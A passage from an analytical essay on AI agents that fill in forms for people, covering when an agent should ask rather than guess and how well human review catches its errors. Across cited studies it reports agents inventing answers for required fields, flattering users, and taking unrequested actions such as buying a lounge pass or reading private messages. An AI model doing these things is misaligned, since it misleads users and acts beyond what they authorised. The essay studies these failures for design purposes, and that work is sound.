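Li and colleagues then tried two remedies on GPT-6 Astra. Forcing it to ask at least one question before acting barely changed its completion rate on the rephrased tasks, which was 42.1% with the forced question and 43.4% without it. Showing it the user's profile didn't restore performance either. When it had the profile, it gave the older users shorter answers to their requests for information, and those answers met fewer of the requirements.

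The failure of forced questions is weaker evidence against asking than it first appears, because the simulated users who answered them were unreliable. 78% of their answers added details that weren't in the task. In one case, an agent asked which year a request referred to. All four simulated users answered 2025 or 2026, but the website only had data for 2024, and all four attempts failed. A real person can also give a mistaken answer, but Dana knows how much she cares about quiet better than a language model playing her would.

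Missing information also explained only part of the drop. In 60% of the cases that lost points, the agent had used what the user said and still got a requirement wrong. In 17%, it lost points only on things the user had never mentioned. PersonaCUABench therefore gives fairly good evidence that agents choose their questions badly, but much weaker evidence that better questions wouldn't help.

### When a question is worth asking

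Turned round, the rule for letting an agent answer means that it should ask when the chance of error, e, times the harm of a wrong answer, h, exceeds the burden of the question, c:

e × h > c

or, dividing by h, when e is greater than c/h. In the table, the burden of one short question counts as 1 and the other numbers are invented.

| Field | Chance of error | Harm if wrong | Expected harm | Ask if the chance of error is above | Decision |
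|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How did you hear about us? | 60% | 0.5 | 0.3 | Never | Guess |
| Date of birth, from the saved profile | 0.1% | 200 | 0.2 | 0.5% | Copy |
| Preferred time for a viewing | 30% | 10 | 3 | 10% | Ask |
| Importance of quiet | 50% | 100 | 50 | 1% | Ask |

The agent should guess on the field it is most likely to get wrong, because that answer hardly matters. For the field about quiet, it would have to be 99% sure before it could answer without asking the person, and digital twins are far less accurate than that on preferences.

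The rule works only if the agent's estimate of e is accurate. Suppose it estimates a 5% chance that its guess about viewing times is wrong, when the real chance is 30%. It calculates an expected harm of 0.5 and doesn't ask. Over 100 such fields, its guesses would do 300 units of harm, while the burden of asking every time would have been 100 units. An agent that overestimates e wastes effort instead. If the real chance of error is 2% but the agent puts it at 20%, it will ask 100 questions to prevent 20 units of harm.

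An agent also needs to know which of its answers are likely to be wrong, not just how often it is wrong on average. Suppose a form has 100 fields and the agent would guess 80 of them correctly. Each wrong answer does 10 units of harm, and each question to the person does 1. Guessing every field would then do 200 units of harm, and asking about every field would do 100. If the agent could identify the 20 fields it would get wrong and ask only about those, the total would fall to 20. An agent that reports 80% confidence for every field is right about its average accuracy but can't identify those 20. For each field, the expected harm is 2 from guessing and 1 from asking, so the agent should ask about all 100, which makes it no better than a blank form.

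None of the benchmarks described here tested whether agents' confidence matches their accuracy. A common way to estimate confidence is to run a model several times and count how often it gives the same answer. This could fail when a model keeps repeating the same mistake. In the puzzles of Hosseini and colleagues, the models made the same unsupported assumption almost every time. If Dana's agent always takes a lease above a bar as a sign that Dana tolerates noise, it will enter a 2 on every run and appear certain.

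Asking the person is also less useful if their reply is unreliable. If r is the chance that the reply is wrong, the condition becomes (e − r) × h > c. For someone who has never heard of energy ratings, r may be almost as high as e.

With Sonnet 5, the extra step that Ning and colleagues tried added 178 questions and uncovered 67 more of the details that only Jordan knew, or about 2.7 extra questions per detail. With Qwen3.8-27B, it took about 1.7. By the same rule, the step is worthwhile with Sonnet 5 if getting one of those details spares the user more trouble than 2.7 questions cause. That is very likely true when the detail prevents a flight from being booked on the wrong dates, but it may not be true when the detail is a seat preference at a restaurant.

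### What a question costs

How much of a burden a question is depends on who has to answer it and when. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can learn how people want to be helped, including when the agent may act alone and how it should ask for missing information. They based four simulated users on characters from two television comedies and followed them through 99 sessions over four simulated months. In about a third of cases, a user wanted different treatment at work and in private life. Each user also changed five preferences during that period, for instance after an agent sent a message too early.

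Agents then had to choose the treatment that the user would want. Choosing at random would have been right 45.2% of the time, and agents with no memory of the user were right 49.6% of the time. Three memory systems that search past conversations did no better. A fourth, which keeps notes in a file that the agent reads in full, reached 59.2%, but it led agents to apply work preferences to private life and vice versa. In two cases that the researchers examined closely, the user's objection was stored but the search hadn't found it.

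The benchmark doesn't measure the burden of a question, so it can't provide a value for c, but it does suggest that a single value would be wrong. Suppose the burden of a question on Dana is 1 in the evening and 5 during a meeting. For a field where an error causes a harm of 10, the agent should ask in the evening if its chance of error is above 10%, but during the meeting only if it is above 50%, though it could usually wait until the evening to ask.

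Grouping questions also reduces the burden on the person. If an interruption adds 5 units of burden and each answer adds 1, five separate questions add 30 units, while one message with all five adds 10. A question that isn't worth asking alone may be worth adding to a message the agent has to send anyway.

When Li and colleagues told the agents a user's preference outright, the agents selected it at least 96% of the time. A plain setting such as "up to three questions per form, after six o'clock" may therefore work better than relying on the agent to infer the user's habits. But the agents didn't always act on the preferences they were told. For two of the settings on how to gather information, they still mostly asked too little and made assumptions about the rest.

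### Three remedies

The first remedy is to let every field accept "unknown". Usman recommends this for any required field with a fixed list of options, and for GPT-5.5 it cut invented answers from 100% to zero. It did little for Claude Sonnet 4.6 or most of the downloadable models, so form designers can't rely on it unless they know which agent will fill in the form. As with labels, applicants may avoid "unknown" if they fear that a landlord will count it against their application.

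An agent's maker could get much of the benefit without the landlord's help. The agent would first write a private draft that allows "ask Dana" in every field, and would fill in the landlord's form only after Dana replied. Claude Opus 4.8 did something similar unprompted in the support-ticket test. Instead of the required fields, it returned a short record with the status "insufficient data" and a reason, which a program could easily turn into a question.

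The second remedy is to train agents to ask. Microsoft did this with Fara-1.5, though its rule doesn't cover answers that an agent could infer. If a correct entry earns a point, while a wrong entry and a question both earn nothing, an agent scores better on average by guessing, even when its guess has a 90% chance of being wrong. If training instead only deducts points, 1 for a question and 10 for a wrong entry, asking scores better once the chance of error passes 10%, as in the rule for viewing times. Without the penalty for questions, an agent could score perfectly by asking about everything. But trainers would have to decide how harmful an error is in each kind of field, and an agent that learned from one invented user might learn only what that user keeps private.

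The third remedy is a list of fields whose answers the agent may never infer, such as declarations, consents and ratings of the user's own preferences. This requires no estimate of confidence, and software outside the model can enforce it by rejecting any entry in those fields that didn't come from the user. The software could also clear preselected answers before the agent starts, so that defaults don't bypass the check. Marking a field as required isn't enough, because GPT-5.5 filled in every ordinary required field.

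A fixed list is crude. Dana would have to rate quiet on each new form, even if she had answered a nearly identical question the day before, unless the list allowed the agent to reuse recent answers. Somebody also has to sort the fields, and a harmless-looking menu labeled "contact preferences" may include a consent. With current agents, though, the list looks like the safest of the three for fields where a mistake could have serious consequences. For the many small fields, a private draft and an occasional question are probably enough.

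### A test with real users

An experiment comparing people's unaided answers on realistic forms with their own assistants' answers could also show whether agents can be trusted to decide when to ask. For each field, the assistant would record its best answer, its estimate of the chance that the answer is wrong, and whether it would ask the person. If the estimates are accurate, about 100 of every 1,000 answers given a 10% chance of error should differ from the person's own.

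Besides participants' ratings of the harm from each mistake, the researchers would need to know how much payment participants want for being interrupted. They could find out by offering small payments for answering extra questions at different times of day. Half of the forms should have required fields and the other half an "unknown" option, to test whether the format changes what agents do when they can ask a real person.

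Researchers could then compare the total burden of errors and questions under four policies: never ask, always ask, ask only about a fixed list of fields, and let the assistant decide. The assistant would have to beat the fixed list, including for people with unusual preferences, because the list takes almost no work to build and doesn't depend on the assistant's judgment. If it couldn't, its maker should use the list and have the assistant ask Dana about quiet, no matter how sure it is of the answer.

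## Whether people catch wrong answers on review

However carefully an agent chooses its questions, it will fill in some fields without asking, and Dana's review is then the last chance to catch a mistake. Suppose a longer application has 40 fields and the agent gets each one right 95% of the time. The form will contain two errors on average. If errors in different fields are independent, the chance of having none is

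0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13

so only about 13% of such forms are fully correct. The table shows how much a review would improve on that.

| Share of errors the reviewer catches | Errors left per form | Forms with no errors left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 13% |
| A third | 1.3 | 26% |
| Half | 1.0 | 36% |
| Nine-tenths | 0.2 | 82% |

If forms contain two errors on average, a reviewer who catches half of the errors leaves an average of one per form, and almost two-thirds of the forms still contain at least one. For 95% of forms to be error-free, she would have to catch about 97% of the errors.

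Errors often come in clusters. An agent that opens the wrong payslip may get the employer, the income and the start date wrong together. If the average stays at two errors per form, clustering means that more forms have no errors and the rest have several each. The catch rate also doesn't show which errors remain. If Dana corrects every wrong date and misses every wrong rating, she may catch half of the errors, but her ratings are no more accurate than they were before she reviewed them.

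None of the studies described here measured how often people catch mistakes on a form their own assistant filled in. The evidence comes from surveys, tax returns, a market run by agents, and people who supervised agents on other tasks.

### Reminders that were wrong

Long-running surveys often remind people of their last answer before asking about the present, a method called dependent interviewing. An interviewer might mention that someone was working as a pharmacist last year and ask whether they still are. This saves time and avoids recording a job change when someone has only described the same job differently.

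A processing mistake in a German survey gave some households a false reminder of their earlier answers. *Dependent Interviewing and Sub-Optimal Responding* (Eggs and Jäckle, 2015) studied 393 households that had told an interviewer their welfare benefit had ended. At the next interview, the question stated that they had still been receiving it at the time of the last one, and asked until when it had continued. Official payment records, which could be checked for most of these households, confirmed that the reminder was wrong for 280 of them, and 64.3% of those 280 did not correct it. A reviewer who missed the same share of errors would leave 1.3 errors on the 40-field form.

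People missed the error most often when it was close to the truth. If the benefit had ended one to three months before the earlier interview, 80.4% accepted the false reminder, compared with 48.2% if it had ended at least 14 months before. People who had gone on and off the benefit more than once were also more likely to accept it. Signs of low effort, such as rounding most figures or showing little interest, didn't predict acceptance, so the main cause seems to have been difficulty remembering. A warning to read carefully would not fix that. If Dana's agent misstates when she left a job, she may need to see the final payslip beside the date to notice the mistake.

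The false reminder may also have led to further errors. Among people who did not correct it, 12.0% then misreported whether they were currently receiving the benefit, compared with 1.0% of those who did. Some of that difference may come from the first group's more complicated histories.

Eggs and Jäckle also describe a similar mistake in an American survey. It affected 610 people, and only a third of them corrected it. That study had no payment records, so some of the reminders may have been true. An accurate draft can also correct a person's own mistake. In the German survey, 74 households had wrongly said that their benefit had ended, and 68 of them accepted the reminder that it hadn't.

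People might catch more wrong answers on a review page than they did with the German interviewers, whose question gave them no obvious way to disagree. But the German respondents had only one fact to check at that moment, and it was about their own household's income.

### Tax returns that arrive filled in

Several governments send people tax returns that already contain figures from employers and banks. In *Do Behavioral Nudges in Prepopulated Tax Forms Affect Compliance?*, Fonseca and Grimshaw tested what happens when those figures are wrong. British taxpayers received the income and expenses of an invented person and completed that person's return online. They kept the money left after tax and any fines, and faced an audit risk of at most 10%. When the return arrived with figures that understated the tax due, compliance dropped significantly. The researchers concluded that governments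 should fill in returns only with highly reliable information.

The experiment also tested messages to participants. The *prepopulation experiment protocol* includes a fixed message telling them that most people in their circumstances entered an income above 40,000 and that lower figures were more likely to lead to an audit. Fixed messages didn't raise compliance, but messages that responded to what the participant entered did. An agent could similarly question an income that doesn't match the person's payslips, although it would have to know which figure to trust.

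These results don't show how often people overlook errors, because participants had the correct figures in front of them and gained by leaving a low one alone. An experiment by Wilco van Dijk and colleagues, summarized in NIAS's *How choice architecture can promote and undermine tax compliance*, suggests how much that incentive matters. Compliance was highest with correct figures, followed by blank returns, returns that overstated the tax, and returns that understated it. Some participants had to confirm that every figure was accurate, which helped only when the return overstated the tax. Fochmann, Müller and Overesch (2021), in *Less cheating?*, likewise found that correct figures improved compliance over a blank form, but figures that understated income did not.

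A confirmation box may therefore work best on errors that hurt the person who ticks it. The agent's figure of 3,800 makes Dana a stronger applicant, so she has less reason to check it than she would have to check 3,000.

People also have to notice what a draft leaves out. In *Prefilled Income Tax Returns and Tax Compliance*, Kotakorpi and Laamanen studied a change in Finland in the mid-1990s, when some taxpayers began to receive partly completed returns, which they had to send back only if any income information was wrong or missing. These taxpayers ended up with more of the deductions that the tax office had filled in, but claimed fewer of those they had to add themselves. They also reported less of the income that they had to declare themselves. The researchers didn't have people's true earnings, so they couldn't tell which returns were more accurate.

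*The Effects of Prefilled Tax Returns on Taxpayer Compliance* describes two American experiments on income that leaves no paper trail, such as cash tips. People complied less when the prepared return omitted this income than when they filled in the whole return themselves, but they complied more when it included an estimate. This favors having the agent draft answers, since even a rough guess can remind users of something they might otherwise skip. A review page should at least list the optional fields the agent left empty.

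### Trusting an agent one helped to design

Dana might do better to check the agent's description of her before it fills in anything. Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, tried this with 12 people in Britain, on the topic of household energy. Each person completed a survey about their values, home and attitudes, and GPT-5 used the answers to write a description of them. In an online interview scheduled for an hour, they corrected the description, then compared their own answers to three scenarios with those of an agent using the corrected version. If the answers differed substantially, the software revised the description to reflect the person's comments and ran the test again.

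Afterwards, 10 of the 12 strongly agreed that the agent represented their preferences well. But each person and their agent had separately answered questions about five other energy scenarios, and their answers matched much less consistently. Some agents took the same side as their person on every question, and others on almost none. The agents did well on the two questions where most participants leaned the same way, and worse where opinion was divided. Whenever a person and their agent took opposite sides on slowing electric car charging when little renewable power was available, the agent was in favor and the person against.

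People sometimes chose "neither", but the agents never did, and the agents were more likely to support or oppose something "strongly". When a question asked for a number, people's answers varied widely while the agents' clustered around the middle of the scale. Nobody could have seen these patterns by reviewing a single agent's answers.

Correcting an agent can fix one answer without capturing the view behind it. One participant opposed a special energy tariff for struggling households, but the agent kept supporting it until its description included this objection. In the later survey, the agent opposed a related proposal on the same grounds, but the participant was neutral.

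Fell calls the process an "overtrust engine" and suggests several reasons why it may have led participants to trust the agents more than their accuracy justified. Participants saw only the interview tests, which usually ended with an answer they liked, and never saw the later comparison. People also tend to accept general statements as personal when they are presented that way, as with horoscopes, and to value things they helped make. The agents' answers could also be flattering. One participant favored a requirement that would discourage people from sitting and watching television all day. The agent mentioned the difficulties poorer households might face, and the participant said it had captured everything they would want.

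Fell warns against treating counts from 12 people as rates for other people. Few people have settled views on energy tariffs, so the later survey answers aren't a fixed truth. The study also had no comparison group whose agents were built without their help, so it can't show that helping to build the agents caused the trust. But it is a reason not to treat Dana's satisfaction with her agent's profile as evidence that the agent's next answer is right.

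### Worse deals that people did not notice

Poor results may not reduce people's satisfaction much either. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in which agents traded the belongings of 69 employees who had volunteered. It concerns trading rather than forms. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and the agents then negotiated without asking for their approval.

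The company ran four versions of the market and carried out the trades from only one. In two versions, some people had Claude Opus 4.5 as their agent and others had the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, and Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38.

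Participants then looked at what they would have bought and sold in each version, without knowing which model had represented them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed version and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus results higher and 11 the Haiku results. If people had no preference, a split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time. On a fairness scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals at 4.05 and Haiku's at 4.06. This fits the lottery experiment, in which people were poor at choosing the agent that predicted them better.

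Participants who ranked the Haiku version higher weren't necessarily mistaken, because it might have included something they particularly wanted. The fairness ratings are harder to explain that way. But fairness to both sides isn't the same as getting a good price, and a participant who sold a bicycle for $38 may have thought that was reasonable until they considered the $65.

One participant's agent bought him the exact model of snowboard he already owned. The agent had inferred his taste well, but he would presumably have left an order form blank, and he would almost certainly have refused the purchase if the agent had asked him first. Review can work very well for mistakes that are obvious to the user, but much less well for subtler ones, such as a price that is three dollars too high.

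### Agreeing with the draft

If Dana reads the agent's answer of 2 for quiet and leaves it, she may have missed that it was wrong, or she may have come to agree with it. In Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, people approved text that gave a different impression of them than their own words did. In the main study, 1,501 British adults rated their agreement with political proposals, and for each one listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. An AI model then wrote a paragraph based on the rating, the reasons or the person's own paragraph, and the person had to edit it until it reflected their opinion.

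Writers changed the AI's paragraph only 23% of the time, and usually very little. In 63% of cases, they preferred it to their own paragraph for communicating their opinion. Other people rated both versions without knowing which was which. On scales from 0 to 100, the approved AI text made the writers seem 4.5 points more extreme in their politics and 7.8 points more confident than their own text did. Across 20 such qualities, the average distortion was 10.5 points when the model had seen only the person's numerical rating, and 4.8 points when it had rewritten their full paragraph.

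Most writers said they wouldn't want AI to make them seem more extreme. In a second study, Röttger and colleagues added a pop-up that in some cases warned people of this, but it had no reliable effect on how often they edited the text or preferred it. People may have accepted the distortion in exchange for clearer writing. The experiment shows that people can approve an answer that differs from one they wrote themselves a few minutes earlier. It doesn't show that the writers' opinions changed, because it measured the impression the text gave readers.

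There is some evidence that suggestions also change opinions. *Reactive Writers* (2026) studied people writing with an AI that suggests how to continue. It cites earlier experiments in which autocomplete changed what people wrote and the attitudes they later reported. In the new study, suggestions arrived while people were still working out what to say, and influenced which ideas they pursued next. *Reactive Writers* notes that its findings are not strictly causal.

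People can fail to object when a different answer replaces their own. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose the better of two chatbot replies in a series of pairs. Four times per person, the next page presented the reply they had rejected as their choice and asked them to explain why it was better. Participants detected only 9% of these swaps, and 39 of the 50 detected none. However, nine of those who had raised no objection described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards, so people who don't object haven't always been fooled.

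This is probably close to the worst case for a reviewer, because little depended on the choice and the participants had no history with the subject. Dana does have a history with hers, since she has lived above the bar for three years, and Wu cites detection rates of 33% to 50% for moral and political views. But Wu also cites research in which secretly reversing people's political answers shifted their voting intentions, so if Dana accepts a wrong answer today, she could come to believe it and give it herself on the next form.

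An approved answer is therefore weak evidence of what the person would have said unaided. A company that measures its agent's accuracy by how often users leave entries unchanged would count overlooked errors as successes, along with cases where the agent's answer changed the user's mind.

### One approval or many

Approving a form once at the end takes the least effort, but everything then depends on one decision. Asking the user about each action separately doesn't guarantee careful decisions either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of email and travel. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

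One group approved or refused each action. A second group decided only on the actions an AI reviewer passed on, which included all seven unrequested ones. A third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

| | Every action | AI reviewer | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
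| Unrequested actions approved, when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Approval requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time spent, in seconds | 142 | 120 | 129 |

The group with its own rules blocked the least, mainly because people chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then said yes when asked. They personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. Yan can't say for certain why they approved so many, but they may have felt protected by having written rules. The groups were also not fully comparable, because Yan assigned the last recruits only to the group with rules. The difference from the AI-reviewer group was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

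Not every approval was a mistake, because an action counted as unrequested if the day's tasks didn't call for it, and a traveler might still have welcomed it. Even in the group that decided on everything, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight. It is more worrying that 35% let it read their private messages. On a form, the equivalent would be letting the agent fill in a field the user never meant to answer, like the optional question about health conditions.

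People also tend to pay less attention with practice. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software professionals and surveyed 115 about the permission requests they get from AI coding tools. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. However, 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete something or to gain more privileges, so to some extent people save their attention for riskier requests.

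Salerno and colleagues also cite a 93% approval rate for permission prompts among users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. This doesn't prove that the users were careless, since 93% of the requests may have been reasonable. They cite another study, in which 48 participants preferred confirmations during a task to a single one at the end. But people may prefer a design without catching more errors with it, as Fell's satisfied participants suggest.

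### Pointing to the guesses

A draft that marks its guesses should help users focus on the answers most worth checking. The closest test is in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), which reports three small studies of people checking a web agent's work. In the first, 12 people had the agent compare annual passes with day tickets for an aquarium. In six cases, the agent couldn't find the child price and estimated it. Only three people noticed, and none of them got the right total.

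The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. Another 12 people used both this display and the ordinary log of the agent's steps to judge whether finished answers were correct. They were right 77% of the time with the display and 73% with the log, a difference too small to mean much in a study of this size.

People caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with the ordinary log and 13 of 24 with the list of assumptions, as calculated from the published averages. They were faster with the list, taking about 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the list and 3.6 without it. Some participants said they trusted the result because the process or the assumptions seemed reasonable, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that a column of green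 check marks also raised confidence.

People can check a form about themselves more easily than a web agent's research. Dana knows whether she smokes without opening a screenshot, and a note saying "guessed from your lease" beside the 2 might be enough for her to check that answer. But the researchers wrote the lists of assumptions by hand. A real agent would have to recognize its own assumptions, and agents often failed to do this in the ranking puzzles and the simulated phone tests.

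Flags could also draw attention away from the unflagged fields. Suppose 30 of the 40 fields are facts the agent gets right 99% of the time, and the other ten are guesses it gets right 83% of the time. The form then has an average of 0.3 wrong facts and 1.7 wrong guesses, again two errors in total. The catch rates below are invented.

| What Dana does | Errors left |
|---|---|
| Reviews the whole form and catches half of the errors | 1.00 |
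| Checks only the ten marked guesses and catches half of the errors there | 1.15 |
| Checks only the marked guesses and catches nine-tenths of the errors there | 0.47 |
| Answers five of the ten herself, then reviews the rest and catches half of the errors | 0.58 |

If marking the guesses doesn't raise the catch rate, it saves Dana time but leaves slightly more errors than an ordinary review. It reduces errors only if she becomes much better at spotting wrong guesses. The last design depends less on her catching errors, because she answers five of the questions herself.

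### Designs that remain proposals

In that last design, the agent would ask Dana a few important questions before showing her the draft, and put her answers straight into the fields. None of these studies tested it on a form. The writers in the political study also gave their own opinions first, and still preferred the AI's version. This suggests that the agent shouldn't offer a competing answer after Dana has given hers. If she has entered a 4, a note that the agent would have entered a 2 may only tempt her to compromise. For a fact such as income, pointing out a mismatch with her payslips could be worth the risk, because both figures can be checked.

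The agent could also submit the form and let the person correct it later. The Finnish tax system worked partly this way, since people only had to respond if something was wrong or missing. A later correction helps if the recipient hasn't acted yet, as with a survey that stays open for a week, but it does little if a landlord has already chosen another tenant. It also relies on people going back to a task they thought they had finished.

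Salerno and colleagues advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may reflect fatigue. Under that rule, if Dana leaves the agent's "No" for smoking unchanged on six applications, the agent should still store it as a guess. Fell suggests restricting agents to subjects on which their answers have been shown to match the user's, or presenting them as well-informed advisers instead of copies of the person.

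### A trial with planted errors

A trial could compare these designs. As in the proposed test of accuracy, participants would first complete a 40-field form that their assistant could not see. Two weeks later, the assistant would draft the same form, and the researchers would plant two plausible errors in each draft, one in a fact and one in a preference. They would randomly assign people to approve the whole form once, to review a draft with the assistant's guesses marked, to answer five key questions before seeing the draft, or to correct the form within a week of a mock submission. A fifth group would fill in a blank form again, to show how much answers change without a draft.

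About 200 people in each group would be enough to distinguish a catch rate of 50% from one of 60%, though the study would need somewhat more people if those who miss one error tend to miss the other. Each person should complete several forms over a month or two, since a design that works on the first form may fail by the tenth. The researchers would also count correct entries that people changed to wrong ones, and record how long people took with each design.

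To measure influence separately from oversight, they could vary the draft's rating on one further question. For people whose own earlier rating was 2, 3 or 4, half would see a draft one point higher and half would see one a point lower. Suppose the first half end up 0.5 points above their earlier ratings on average, and the second half 0.3 points below. The two drafts differed by two points and the final answers by 0.8, so the draft's pull is

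0.8 / 2 = 0.4

A pull of 0 would mean that people ignored the draft's number, and 1 that they adopted it completely. If the pull on preferences were close to 0, and people caught a much larger share of wrong answers when guesses were marked than when they gave a single approval, an agent could safely propose a rating for quiet and let Dana correct it. With a pull of 0.4, it should leave the box empty until she has answered, even if she would have approved the number it would have proposed.
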